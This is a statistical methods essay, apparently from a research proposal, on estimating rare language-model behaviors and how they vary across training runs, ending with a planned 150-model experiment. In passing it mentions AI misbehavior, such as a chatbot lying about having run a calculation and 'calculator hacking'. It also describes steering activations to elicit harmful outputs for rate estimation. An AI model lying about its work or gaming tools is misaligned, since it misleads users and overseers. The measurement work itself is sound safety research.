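Items that a model passes about 70% of the time keep scores away from the floor and ceiling, but some dispositions have no natural items like that. For example, a chatbot might lie about having run a calculation in one response out of a thousand. Measuring that rate takes many responses from each model, and measuring how much it varies between training runs also takes many models. People often confuse these two sample sizes, but more responses per model can't make up for too few models, or vice versa.

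### Responses per model and number of runs

Suppose a researcher trains several models with the same recipe and collects $n$ responses from each. If a behavior occurs at an average rate $p$, the variance of the measured rates across models is about

$$\text{observed variance} = \sigma_t^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The first term is the square of the spread, and the second is sampling noise. Collecting more responses per model reduces only the noise. Training more models reduces neither term, but it gives a better estimate of their sum.

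If a behavior appears in 1% of responses and each model is sampled 100 times, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, as large as the rate itself. Ten models with the same true rate could easily show the behavior 0, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 0 times. One would look three times as bad as the average, and four would seem never to show the behavior.

The researcher can remove the noise by estimating its variance for each model as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$, where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, and subtracting the average from the observed variance. The ten counts have a variance of 1.11 squared points, and the average noise variance is 0.99. That leaves 0.12, so the estimated spread falls from 1.05 points to 0.35. Another ten identical models might give a negative variance estimate. When averaging over many traits, it is best to keep the negative estimates and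 take the square root after averaging, because replacing them with zeros would make the noisiest tests look sensitive.

The term $p(1-p)/n$ is correct if each model gets its own random prompts, but it is too large if all the models answer the same prompts, as they usually do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a single answer into two parts. If the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, the total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from which prompt the model gets and 1/6 from randomness in its answer. When models share prompts, a hard prompt lowers every model's score, so most of the 1/12 does not make the models differ. Subtracting the full 1/4 could then hide a real spread. For a better estimate, the researcher can make a table with one row per run and one column per prompt, subtract the row and column averages, and use the variance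 of what remains.

Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that retraining with new seeds and testing on the same questions doesn't show how much the result depends on those questions. Ten runs may agree closely on 100 flattery prompts but disagree on another 100. An error bar for the spread across runs should therefore account for the choice of both the prompts and the runs.

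The next table shows how the two sample sizes trade off for a 1% behavior whose true spread is 0.3 in log-odds. The last column is the standard error of the recipe's average log-odds.

| Runs | Responses per run | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.07 |

Doubling the runs helps as much here as collecting ten times as many responses from each.

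Published sample-size formulas often don't account for variation between training runs. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 970 questions. That is enough to show that model A flatters more than model B, but not that A's training recipe produces more flattery than B's.

The same two variances determine how much noise weakens a correlation. In the correction given earlier, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced, the value of $k$ for each behavior is

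$$k = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \text{sampling noise variance}}$$

Suppose two rare behaviors each have a true spread of 0.5 points and noise of 1 point. Then $k$ is 0.2 for both, and even if their true rates are perfectly correlated, the observed correlation will be only about 0.2. With 10,000 responses per model instead of 100, the observed correlation would be 0.96. The correction requires separate responses for each behavior, because otherwise the noise in the two scores may be correlated. With few runs, the correction can also give impossible values above 1.

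### Noise in small mathematics tests

Capability scores can be just as noisy as disposition scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on competition mathematics, changing only the random seed used for sampling responses. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the higher figures are probably the gap between a model's best and worst results. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations.

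Averaging works about as well as theory predicts. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used 32 responses per problem on the same 30 problems, and scores from repeated evaluations of fixed models had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Multiplying by the square root of 32 gives a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points for one response per problem. A researcher who compared AIME scores based on single responses with refusal rates from thousands of prompts could find that mathematical ability was less stable than refusal, even if neither had changed.

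Some researchers try to avoid this noise by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next token. Miller advises against this because it changes what the test measures. Setting the temperature to zero also hides rare behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response.

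Even at temperature zero, results aren't fully repeatable. In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an unchanged model answered the same 200 mathematics problems twice. It seemed to lose the ability to solve nine of them and gain the ability to solve six others, mostly because of how the server grouped the requests.

### The cost of rarity

If a behavior occurs $x$ times in $n$ responses, the standard error of its log-odds is approximately

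$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{n-x}}$$

The rarer outcome therefore limits the precision. The table shows how many responses each model must give for a standard error of 0.1.

| True rate | Responses per model | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 200 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 110 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |

Thirty runs would need three million responses for the 0.1% behavior but only 12,000 for the 50% one. Rarer behaviors have smaller standard errors in percentage points, but the changes to be detected are smaller too. With 400 responses, the standard error is 2.5 points at a rate of 50% and 0.5 points at a rate of 1%, where a doubling to 2% is a change of only one point.

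The usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare behaviors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a behavior never occurs in the test, the standard error is zero and the interval includes only zero, even though the true rate may be higher.

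The Wilson interval fixes this by computing the standard error from each possible true rate, not from the measured one. It contains every $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a value of $p$ only if, under that value, a result at least as extreme in the observed direction would have a probability below 2.5%. Here are all three intervals for 100 responses.

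| Occurrences | Familiar interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for simple rates, since exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

When a behavior never appears in a sample, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ responses is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if 100 responses contain no lies, the rate is probably below 3%. (The table's limits are slightly higher because its intervals are two-sided.) In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI predicted that any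 new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in less than about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high for one behavior takes about 100,000 conversations without a case.

The rule applies to rare successes too. Xu and colleagues examined a statistic that counts a mathematics problem as newly within reach if a model fails it 128 times before training and solves it at least once in 128 attempts afterward. But 128 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 2.3%. When they retested the same model without training it, it solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved before, which the statistic would count as gains.

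### Responses that come in clusters

All these formulas assume independent responses, and 20 responses to the same prompt aren't independent. If a model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again. With $m$ responses to each prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between responses to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 prompts, 20 responses per prompt, and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, the 2,000 responses give about as much precision as 190 independent ones. Collecting 1,000 responses per prompt would raise that number only to about 200, so getting much more precision requires more prompts.

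Similar prompts also form clusters. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, confidence intervals adjusted for clustering were still too narrow when there were only a few clusters. They got accurate intervals from a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

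Requests that test refusal are often more alike than algebra problems, so a refusal score from a thousand requests can be much less precise than an algebra score from a thousand problems. Small sets of prompts are especially unreliable. With 10 prompts, Xu and colleagues found that self-training had lowered refusals by 10 points, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three later measurements gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and the team concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

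### How little a few runs reveal about spread

If a trait's scores are normally distributed across $R$ independent runs with an observed standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

$$s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. The last column of the next table shows how many times larger one standard deviation must be than another to differ at the 5% level, if each comes from its own set of $R$ runs.

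| Runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of $s$ | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 1.45 |

With three runs per trait, dispositions could look five times as variable as capabilities by chance. Thirty runs are usually enough to detect a twofold difference in variability, but not a 1.2-fold difference. The measured spread across runs includes sampling noise, so it reflects the true spread only if each model gives enough responses to make that noise small.

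In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning experiment, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three seeds. They report a sampling error of ±3.4 points for the test. If that is a 95% interval, removing the sampling error lowers the standard deviation only to about 4 points. The small number of seeds is a much larger source of uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 28 points.

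The experiments by Xu and colleagues show how easy it is to see a difference in stability without enough evidence for one. One self-training method changed a model's mathematics accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across three seeds. With another method, all three changes were between +5.6 and +6.9 points. The standard deviations are about 3.5 and 0.7 points, so the first method looks five times as variable, but this is below the required ratio of 6.2.

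The intervals also depend heavily on the assumption that results are normally distributed across runs. Under the invented recipe where half of all runs end at a refusal rate of 80% and half at 40%, three runs have a one-in-four chance of all ending at the same rate. The estimated spread and both ends of its interval are then zero, although the true spread is 20 points. If only one run in twenty ends at 40%, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing the low outcome.

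When runs form clusters, it is better to report the share of runs in each cluster with a binomial interval. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got one low result in three runs, and the Wilson interval for that share is 6% to 79%. Ten runs with no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

### A study that reports a range

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) is a good example of how to report results from only a few runs. Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples of short, plainly formatted Korean answers, using three seeds. The resulting models answered 8,139 questions about social groups, each accompanied by a text that didn't contain the answer, so the right choice was "unknown". The share of questions on which the model chose the stereotyped option rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66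 points for the three seeds.

Han reports this as an increase of 0.57 to 1.24 points and explains that three runs don't give a stable estimate of the variability. The formula above gives an interval of 0.19 to 2.3 points for the standard deviation of 0.37. Retesting one unchanged model moved the measure by only 0.013 points, so randomness in the evaluation can't explain the differences between seeds.

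The questions came from 264 templates. In tests that treated the questions as independent, the change in how often the model answered at all was significant for every seed. When Han resampled whole templates instead, only the first seed's increase was clearly above zero, both for answering and for choosing the stereotyped option.

Three control runs used the same prompts with the original long answers. All three made the model answer less often, while all three runs with short answers made it answer more often. A permutation test compares this result with all 20 ways of dividing the six runs into two groups of three. Two of those ways separate the results completely, so the p-value can't go below 0.10. With four runs per group, it could be as low as 0.03.

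Another version of the training data kept the answers short but preserved their expressions of doubt. Training on it with three different seeds changed the answer rate by −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points. A researcher with only one run could have reported a clear effect in either direction, but Han concludes that the experiment doesn't show which feature of the answers matters.

### Measuring rare behaviors with fewer responses

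The simplest way to save responses is to use prompts that make the behavior more common. If a fine-tune adds 1 to the log-odds of lying on every prompt, it raises a rate of 0.1% to 0.27% and a rate of 50% to 73%, and the second change is much easier to detect. But the shift may not be the same on every prompt. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common in a new model. Prompts that had triggered misbehavior before predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than a coin flip. Regenerating responses in ordinary past conversations was right 92% of the time. (Both figures cover only behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.)

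A comparison could still be fair using prompts that elicit the behavior more often, if the same is done for both traits, for example by pairing prompts that tend to provoke flattery with unusually hard algebra problems. Testing prompts with several base rates would show whether the shift in log-odds stays constant.

Estimates based on ordinary conversations can also be far off. For one behavior, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model, and more samples would not have removed those differences.

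Continuous scores such as the refusal margin also reduce the number of responses needed. They remove the noise from sampling answers, which makes up two-thirds of the total variance in Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is spread evenly. As noted earlier, both traits need the same kind of score, and each response should be tested in several phrasings. These scores don't suit tasks where the model reasons before answering.

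Importance sampling is more elaborate. Angell and colleagues modify a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, then sample $k$ responses from this altered model and reweight them:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if response $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each of these is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, so each counts as a thousandth of a case. The original model's estimated harmful rate is then 0.05/500, or 0.01%. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need 10,000 responses to find one case on average. In their experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

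The altered model must be able to produce every harmful response that the original can, and should produce the typical ones often. If fine-tuning gives the original a new way of lying that the altered version rarely uses, a small sample from the altered version will probably miss it. For a fair comparison, the researcher should therefore choose the alteration separately for each trained model and check some estimates by ordinary sampling. The same arithmetic works for rare correct answers if the researcher can build a version of the model that gives them more often.

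*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of extremely long and repetitive responses by multiplying the rates of a series of more common steps. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a response above a first length threshold. The method generates variations of those prompts that also pass it, and finds that one in ten passes a second threshold. If 30% of the variations generated from that group reach the target length, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method can work with as few as 200 responses and needs no access to the model's internals, but the behavior must be measurable by degree.

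The prompts are strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues caution that the rates measured on them don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use, but the rates do allow fair comparisons between models tested on the same prompts. It would be harder to compare flattery with algebra this way, because random strings rarely contain a poem the model could praise or an equation it could solve.

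Finally, a researcher can extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = A\,n^{-c}$$

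and they fit the constants $A$ and $c$ to the ten riskiest prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Another third brings it to 3.1, so the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability above 4.6%.

This method assumes that the later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the test is large enough to reach the part of the curve where the formula holds. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a release is dangerous, but a tenfold error in a small probability is 2.3 in log-odds, which is more than most small perturbations are likely to cause.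 The method also describes the worst prompts, not the average rate. A matching capability measure would be the highest chance of error among thousands of easy algebra problems, since the average score could stay the same while that worst case changed.

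## Testing the difference in a complete experiment

Suppose a fine-tune raises a model's flattery rate by 10 points and lowers its arithmetic accuracy by 5, each with a standard error of 4 points. The change in flattery is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and the change in arithmetic is not (p = 0.21). But the two changes differ in size by only 5 points, with a standard error of 5.7 points (4 times the square root of 2), so the p-value for the difference is 0.38. The experiment therefore provides hardly any evidence that the fine-tune affected the disposition more than the capability.

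Very different p-values can come from similar effects. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The two estimates are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only 1.1 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.28.

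This mistake is common. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found that 78 tested the difference between two effects correctly, while 79 only compared the effects' significance. A later review, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, found that researchers tested whether a treatment affected males and females differently in only 29% of the cases where they could have.

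The correct test can be very simple. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tried an intervention on groups of AI agents. With GPT-4o mini, 84 trials ended in recovery only with the intervention and 29 only without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the numbers were 46 and 49. The difference between the two effects, divided by its standard error, is

$$z = \frac{\ln(84/29) - \ln(46/49)}{\sqrt{1/84 + 1/29 + 1/46 + 1/49}} = 3.8$$

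which is highly significant. A researcher could do the same for a fine-tune by counting the requests that switched between refusal and compliance in each direction, and the arithmetic problems that switched between right and wrong. However, this formula treats every item as independent and ignores variation between training runs, so the result would apply only to the models and traits in the test.

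### The same mistake in research on unconscious priming

In a typical priming experiment, a number appears on a screen for about 40 milliseconds between two strings of random letters. People can barely tell whether it was above or below five. They then classify a second, clearly visible number, and do so faster if it is on the same side of five as the hidden one. Because this effect on reaction times is highly significant despite people's poor accuracy about the hidden number, many researchers concluded that the mind processes the number better than people can report.

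*Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) explains the error with an example about babies. Newborn girls weigh slightly less than boys, so someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right about 55% of the time. If the same person instead averages the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the two averages will differ clearly. Each weight is equally informative in both cases, and the second result looks more impressive only because averaging thousands of weights removes most of the noise.

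The solution is to measure both tasks in the same way. Meyen and colleagues turn each reaction time into a guess, so that a response faster than the person's median counts as a guess that the two numbers were on the same side of five. They then calculate the discriminability $d'$ for both tasks and test the difference. When they repeated a famous experiment with 24 people, the hidden number changed reaction times by 12 milliseconds (p < 0.001), but $d'$ was 0.25 for the reaction times and 0.26 for the direct question. They also reanalyzed 15 influential studies that claimed an advantage for the indirect measure in 44 conditions. The advantage was significant in only eight of those conditions, even under assumptions chosen to make it easier to find.

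A small test can create the same illusion. When Meyen and colleagues kept only seven people and 112 trials each, as in the original experiment, performance on the direct question was no longer significantly above chance (p = 0.085), even though the estimated $d'$ rose to 0.31. Similarly, a study can detect a tiny shift in refusal from thousands of responses but miss a large loss of mathematical skill because it tests only 30 problems.

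### A model for both kinds of trait

A single statistical model can compare many traits at once. Suppose item $i$ tests trait $t$, and let $P_{ri}$ be the probability that run $r$ gives a flattering answer, or a correct one, to that item. The model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{ri}}{1-P_{ri}} = \mu_t + b_i + u_{rt} + v_{ri}$$

$\mu_t$ is the average level of the trait. $b_i$ accounts for differences between items, since some poems draw more flattery than others and some sums are harder. $u_{rt}$ is the run's overall deviation on the trait, and $v_{ri}$ is its further deviation on item $i$. If $\mu_t$ is 0.8, a typical run flatters 69% of the time on a typical item. A run with $u_{rt} = 0.3$ flatters 75% of the time. If that run's $v_{ri}$ is −0.5 for a particular poem, it flatters only 65% of the time on that poem.

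Fitting the model gives three standard deviations for each trait: $\tau_t$ for the items, $\sigma_t$ for the runs' general deviations and $\omega_t$ for their deviations on single items. The trait's spread, in log-odds, is $\sigma_t$. The second measure of instability, $\omega_t$, is how much runs disagree about particular items. It matters because the refusal profiles in the 150-model study changed much more than the overall rates.

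A second equation compares the two kinds of trait:

$$\ln \sigma_t = a + \beta k_t + e_t$$

where $k_t$ is 1 for a disposition and 0 for a capability. The ratio of the typical spreads is $e^{\beta}$. This differs slightly from $R_{\text{spread}}$ because it compares geometric means, which makes it less sensitive to a single very unstable trait. The remaining term $e_t$ has a standard deviation of $\eta$, which describes how much traits of the same kind differ in sensitivity. Fitting the same equation to $\omega_t$ gives a ratio for disagreement about single items.

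To correct for guessing on multiple-choice tests, the statistical model should predict a success rate of $c + (1-c)P_{ri}$, where $c$ is the probability that a guess succeeds. If the trained models come from several data recipes, $u_{rt}$ should have separate parts for the recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training seed, and only the last two count toward the spread.

To estimate $R_{\text{shift}}$, the researcher adds a shift $\delta_t$ for each trait after a fine-tune and estimates the standard deviation of the true shifts, separately for dispositions and capabilities. The simpler method of averaging the absolute measured shifts would count noise as sensitivity. If no trait had changed and every measured shift had a standard error of 5 points, the average absolute shift would still be about 4 points.

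### Why the number of traits limits the conclusion

The sample size for a claim about dispositions in general is the number of traits tested, not the number of prompts. Thousands of prompts about flattery can show precisely how sensitive flattery is, but flattery is only one disposition. Similarly, measuring one man and one woman a thousand times can't show whether men are usually taller.

Suppose dispositions and capabilities are equally sensitive on average, but $\eta$ is 0.5, so about two-thirds of the traits of each kind have a spread within a factor of 1.65 of the typical spread. If a researcher picks one disposition and one capability at random, one will be at least twice as sensitive as the other about a third of the time. Using more prompts would make the researcher more certain that these two traits differ, but it wouldn't show whether dispositions and capabilities differ in general.

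With $K$ traits of each kind, the standard error of $\beta$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}\left(\eta^2 + \frac{1}{2f}\right)}$$

where $f$ is the number of degrees of freedom for estimating each spread. With three pretraining runs for each of 25 recipes, the 150-model study has an $f$ of 50 for pretraining. The next table shows how large the measured ratio must be to differ significantly from 1, ignoring sampling noise.

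| Traits of each kind | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 1.2 |

With 20 traits of each kind, even an unlimited number of runs would lower the required ratio only from 1.39 to 1.38. If $\eta$ were 1, the required ratio would be 1.9. The true value of $\eta$ is unknown, but even closely related traits can differ a lot in how much they vary between runs. In the study by Chang and colleagues, differences between pretraining runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points for refusals of adversarial prompts and 4.1 points for refusals of benign ones.

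The formula also assumes that the traits are a varied sample. Twenty dispositions that include ten kinds of refusal provide less information than twenty unrelated ones. It is best to limit each family of related traits to two or three and give each family its own term in the model.

### Testing the 150 models

A researcher could begin without training anything, because the weights of the 150 models are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Chang and colleagues also released the judge's label for each prompt, but not the models' responses, so testing other traits requires generating new responses. The pretrained models are public too, so the researcher could also check when each trait appeared.

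The experiment would cover 20 capabilities and 20 dispositions, with each capability matched to a disposition of similar breadth. Half of each group would come from pretraining and half from later training.

| Learned in | Capability | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Choosing the grammatical sentence | American or British spelling |
| The usual post-training | Keeping to a requested format | Agreeing with a user's false claim |
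| An added fine-tune | Solving a lookup puzzle with invented rules | Ending answers with a question |

The capabilities tested must be easy, because models with a billion parameters often score near chance on tests such as MMLU. The added fine-tune would teach all 150 models five invented skills and five harmless habits, with 1,000 examples of each. This fine-tune could disturb the other 30 traits, so the researcher should test those first.

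Each trait gets 200 items, and each model gives 20 responses to every item. The researcher can choose the items using 16 other models that Chang and colleagues made from their four pretraining reruns. Those reruns are not among the 75 pretraining runs used to make the 150 models, so chance features of the main data can't influence which items are chosen. A drawback is that all 16 models come from the same data recipe.

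For each trait, the researcher then computes the correlation between item profiles within a pretraining run, between runs of one recipe and between recipes, and the share of variance from each source. Chang and colleagues computed the same measures for refusals. The new experiment would show whether their correlation of 0.811 between runs of one recipe is low compared with the correlations for arithmetic or grammar.

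These correlations need care, because they depend on how much the items differ from one another. In log-odds, the correlation between the item profiles of two runs is

$$\frac{\tau_t^2}{\tau_t^2 + \omega_t^2}$$

If $\omega_t$ is 1 for both traits, but $\tau_t$ is 2 for arithmetic and 1 for flattery, the correlation is 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.5 for flattery. The correlation is higher for arithmetic only because its items vary more in difficulty; runs differ equally on individual items in both tests. The main comparison should therefore use $\omega_t$, with the correlations reported alongside it.

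The variance shares can also be misleading, since a large share of a small total may be a small amount. They are also imprecise for any single trait. Even with 150 models, Chang and colleagues could not establish that pretraining runs contribute more variance to refusal rates than post-training seeds. The difference was 3.1 squared points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 6.9.

### Adding the fine-tunes

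The second arm of the experiment estimates the shifts. The researcher takes three of the 150 models, from different pretraining runs, and fine-tunes each on 84 datasets. Eighty are targeted, with one meant to strengthen and one meant to weaken each of the 40 traits, and four are neutral. Saving checkpoints after 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples gives three doses from each training run. The researcher tests all 40 traits at every checkpoint to get the data for $R_{\text{target}}$, $R_{\text{side}}$ and $R_{\text{neutral}}$.

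As in subliminal learning, even neutral data can pass on the traits of the model that wrote them. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses from three other models, using prompts that did not target any particular disposition. Each copy's dispositions tended to move toward those of the model that wrote its responses. One of the four neutral datasets should therefore contain the tested model's own responses, and the other three should come from different models. Four datasets are still a small sample, so the error bar for $R_{\text{neutral}}$ has to allow for the choice of dataset.

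The researcher must also check that each targeted fine-tune changes its target. When Sadasivan tried to train dispositions such as self-checking into a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the model's score in the corrected evaluation fell by 15.8 points. Sadasivan attributes the drop to training data that compressed the model's reasoning. A fine-tune that fails to teach a disposition doesn't show that the disposition is stable, because the examples may have been bad.

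All 150 models come from one family, and sensitivity can vary greatly between families. At the most unstable setting that Pollanen tested, the variance between seeds was 27 to 2,259 times as high in Mistral-7B as in LLaMA-2-7B, depending on the trait. The fine-tuning arm requires no new pretraining, so checking its results on a larger model from another family would take relatively little compute.

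### What it would cost

Chang and colleagues report that generating and judging 20 responses to 6,226 prompts took an average of 1.87 hours per model on one Nvidia H200 data-center GPU. Their supervised fine-tuning took 17 GPU-hours for two passes through 866,138 examples. At that rate, one pass through 5,000 examples would take about three GPU-minutes. These figures give the following estimate.

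| Part | Models or checkpoints | Responses from each | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing items from a larger pool | 16 | 320,000 | 77 |
| Testing the 150 models | 150 | 160,000 | 360 |
| Testing after the fine-tunes | 756 | 40,000 | 454 |
| All the added training | | | 27 |

The total is about 920 GPU-hours, compared with about 745 for each of Chang and colleagues' pretraining reruns. If an H200 rents for $4 an hour, computing for the whole experiment would cost about $3,700, though longer responses or slow start-up times could raise this considerably. Writing 8,000 good items, making the 84 datasets and having people check the judge would probably cost far more.

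### What to fix in advance

Before testing the 150 models, the researcher should publish the list of traits, how they are paired, and the kind each belongs to, along with the main scale (log-odds) and the alternative scales.

The researcher should exclude traits based only on the pilot results, for example by dropping any trait with an average score below 20% or above 90%, or whose judge agrees poorly with people. Some priming studies excluded people who did well on the direct question, to make sure that the rest were unaware of the hidden numbers. Meyen and colleagues point out that this biases the comparison, because some of the people who remain did badly only by chance. Dropping capabilities that changed a lot, perhaps on the assumption that the fine-tune affected the answer format, would create a similar bias.

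Chang and colleagues wrote a plan before their experiment that limited what they could conclude. They predicted that models from one pretraining run would agree closely about which prompts to refuse even if their safety data differed. They divided the possible correlations into three ranges and wrote down an interpretation for each. The result, 0.558, fell in the lowest range, so they restricted their claim to models with the same safety data. They also disclosed that they had not fully followed another rule. When a check on their training method missed its target on one of seven prompt sets, the plan required them to stop and find out why, but they started the main training runs before finishing that investigation.

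The plan also needs a definition of "no difference". As *Interaction effect* explains, a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that an effect is absent. Equivalence testing does provide evidence that a difference is small. The researcher first chooses a margin, for instance treating any ratio between 0.67 and 1.5 as too close to 1 to matter. Dispositions and capabilities count as equally sensitive only if the whole 90% interval for the ratio lies inside that range. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

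With 20 traits of each kind and $\eta = 0.5$, a measured ratio of 1.1 would establish equivalence, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.44, but a ratio of 1.2 would not, because its interval runs from 0.91 to 1.57. Even if the true ratio were exactly 1, the experiment would establish equivalence only about 59% of the time. With 40 traits of each kind, the chance would be about 94%. A researcher who mainly hopes to show no asymmetry therefore needs more traits than one who expects a ratio of 2.

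### Comparing capabilities with capabilities

The analysis should also compare traits of the same kind. The researcher splits the 20 capabilities at random into two groups of ten, computes the ratio of their typical spreads and repeats this a thousand times. If $\eta$ is 0.5, about 95% of the ratios will lie between 0.64 and 1.56. The researcher then does the same for the dispositions. If the ratios within one kind are often as large as the ratio between the kinds, knowing that a trait is a disposition reveals little about its sensitivity.

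It also helps to divide all 40 traits in other ways, such as by whether they are scored with an answer key or by a judge, or by whether their answers are short or long. If capabilities scored by a judge look twice as sensitive as capabilities scored with an answer key, the judge could explain much of an apparent difference in sensitivity between dispositions and capabilities.

### If no pairing is truly neutral

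A skeptic could accept all of these precautions and still reject the comparison. No objective standard determines whether refusing lock-picking questions is as broad as solving linear equations, or whether 100 examples of flattery are as strong a training signal as 100 solved equations. Different pairs would give a different ratio, so the result might reflect the researcher's choices more than the effects of training.

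This objection is right that no pairing is uniquely correct, but we can calculate how mismatched in breadth the pairs would have to be to produce a misleading ratio. By the square-root rule for averages, breadth alone could turn a true ratio of 1 into a measured ratio of 3 only if each capability score were an average of nine times as many independent parts as its paired disposition score. A measured ratio of 1.2 would require only 1.44 times as many, which could easily happen by accident. This is one reason to choose a margin of at least 1.5.

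For the fine-tunes, the researcher can measure how strongly the data should shift each trait by the gap between the tested model and the model that wrote the data. If the model that wrote a neutral dataset is 2 log-odds more inclined to flatter than the tested model, and also 2 log-odds better at arithmetic, the researcher can compare how far the tested model moves toward it on each trait. This comparison is imperfect because a small model may be able to copy a habit from examples that don't teach it the skill. The invented skills and harmless habits reduce this problem, since the researcher can check beforehand that the model learns both from similar numbers of examples.

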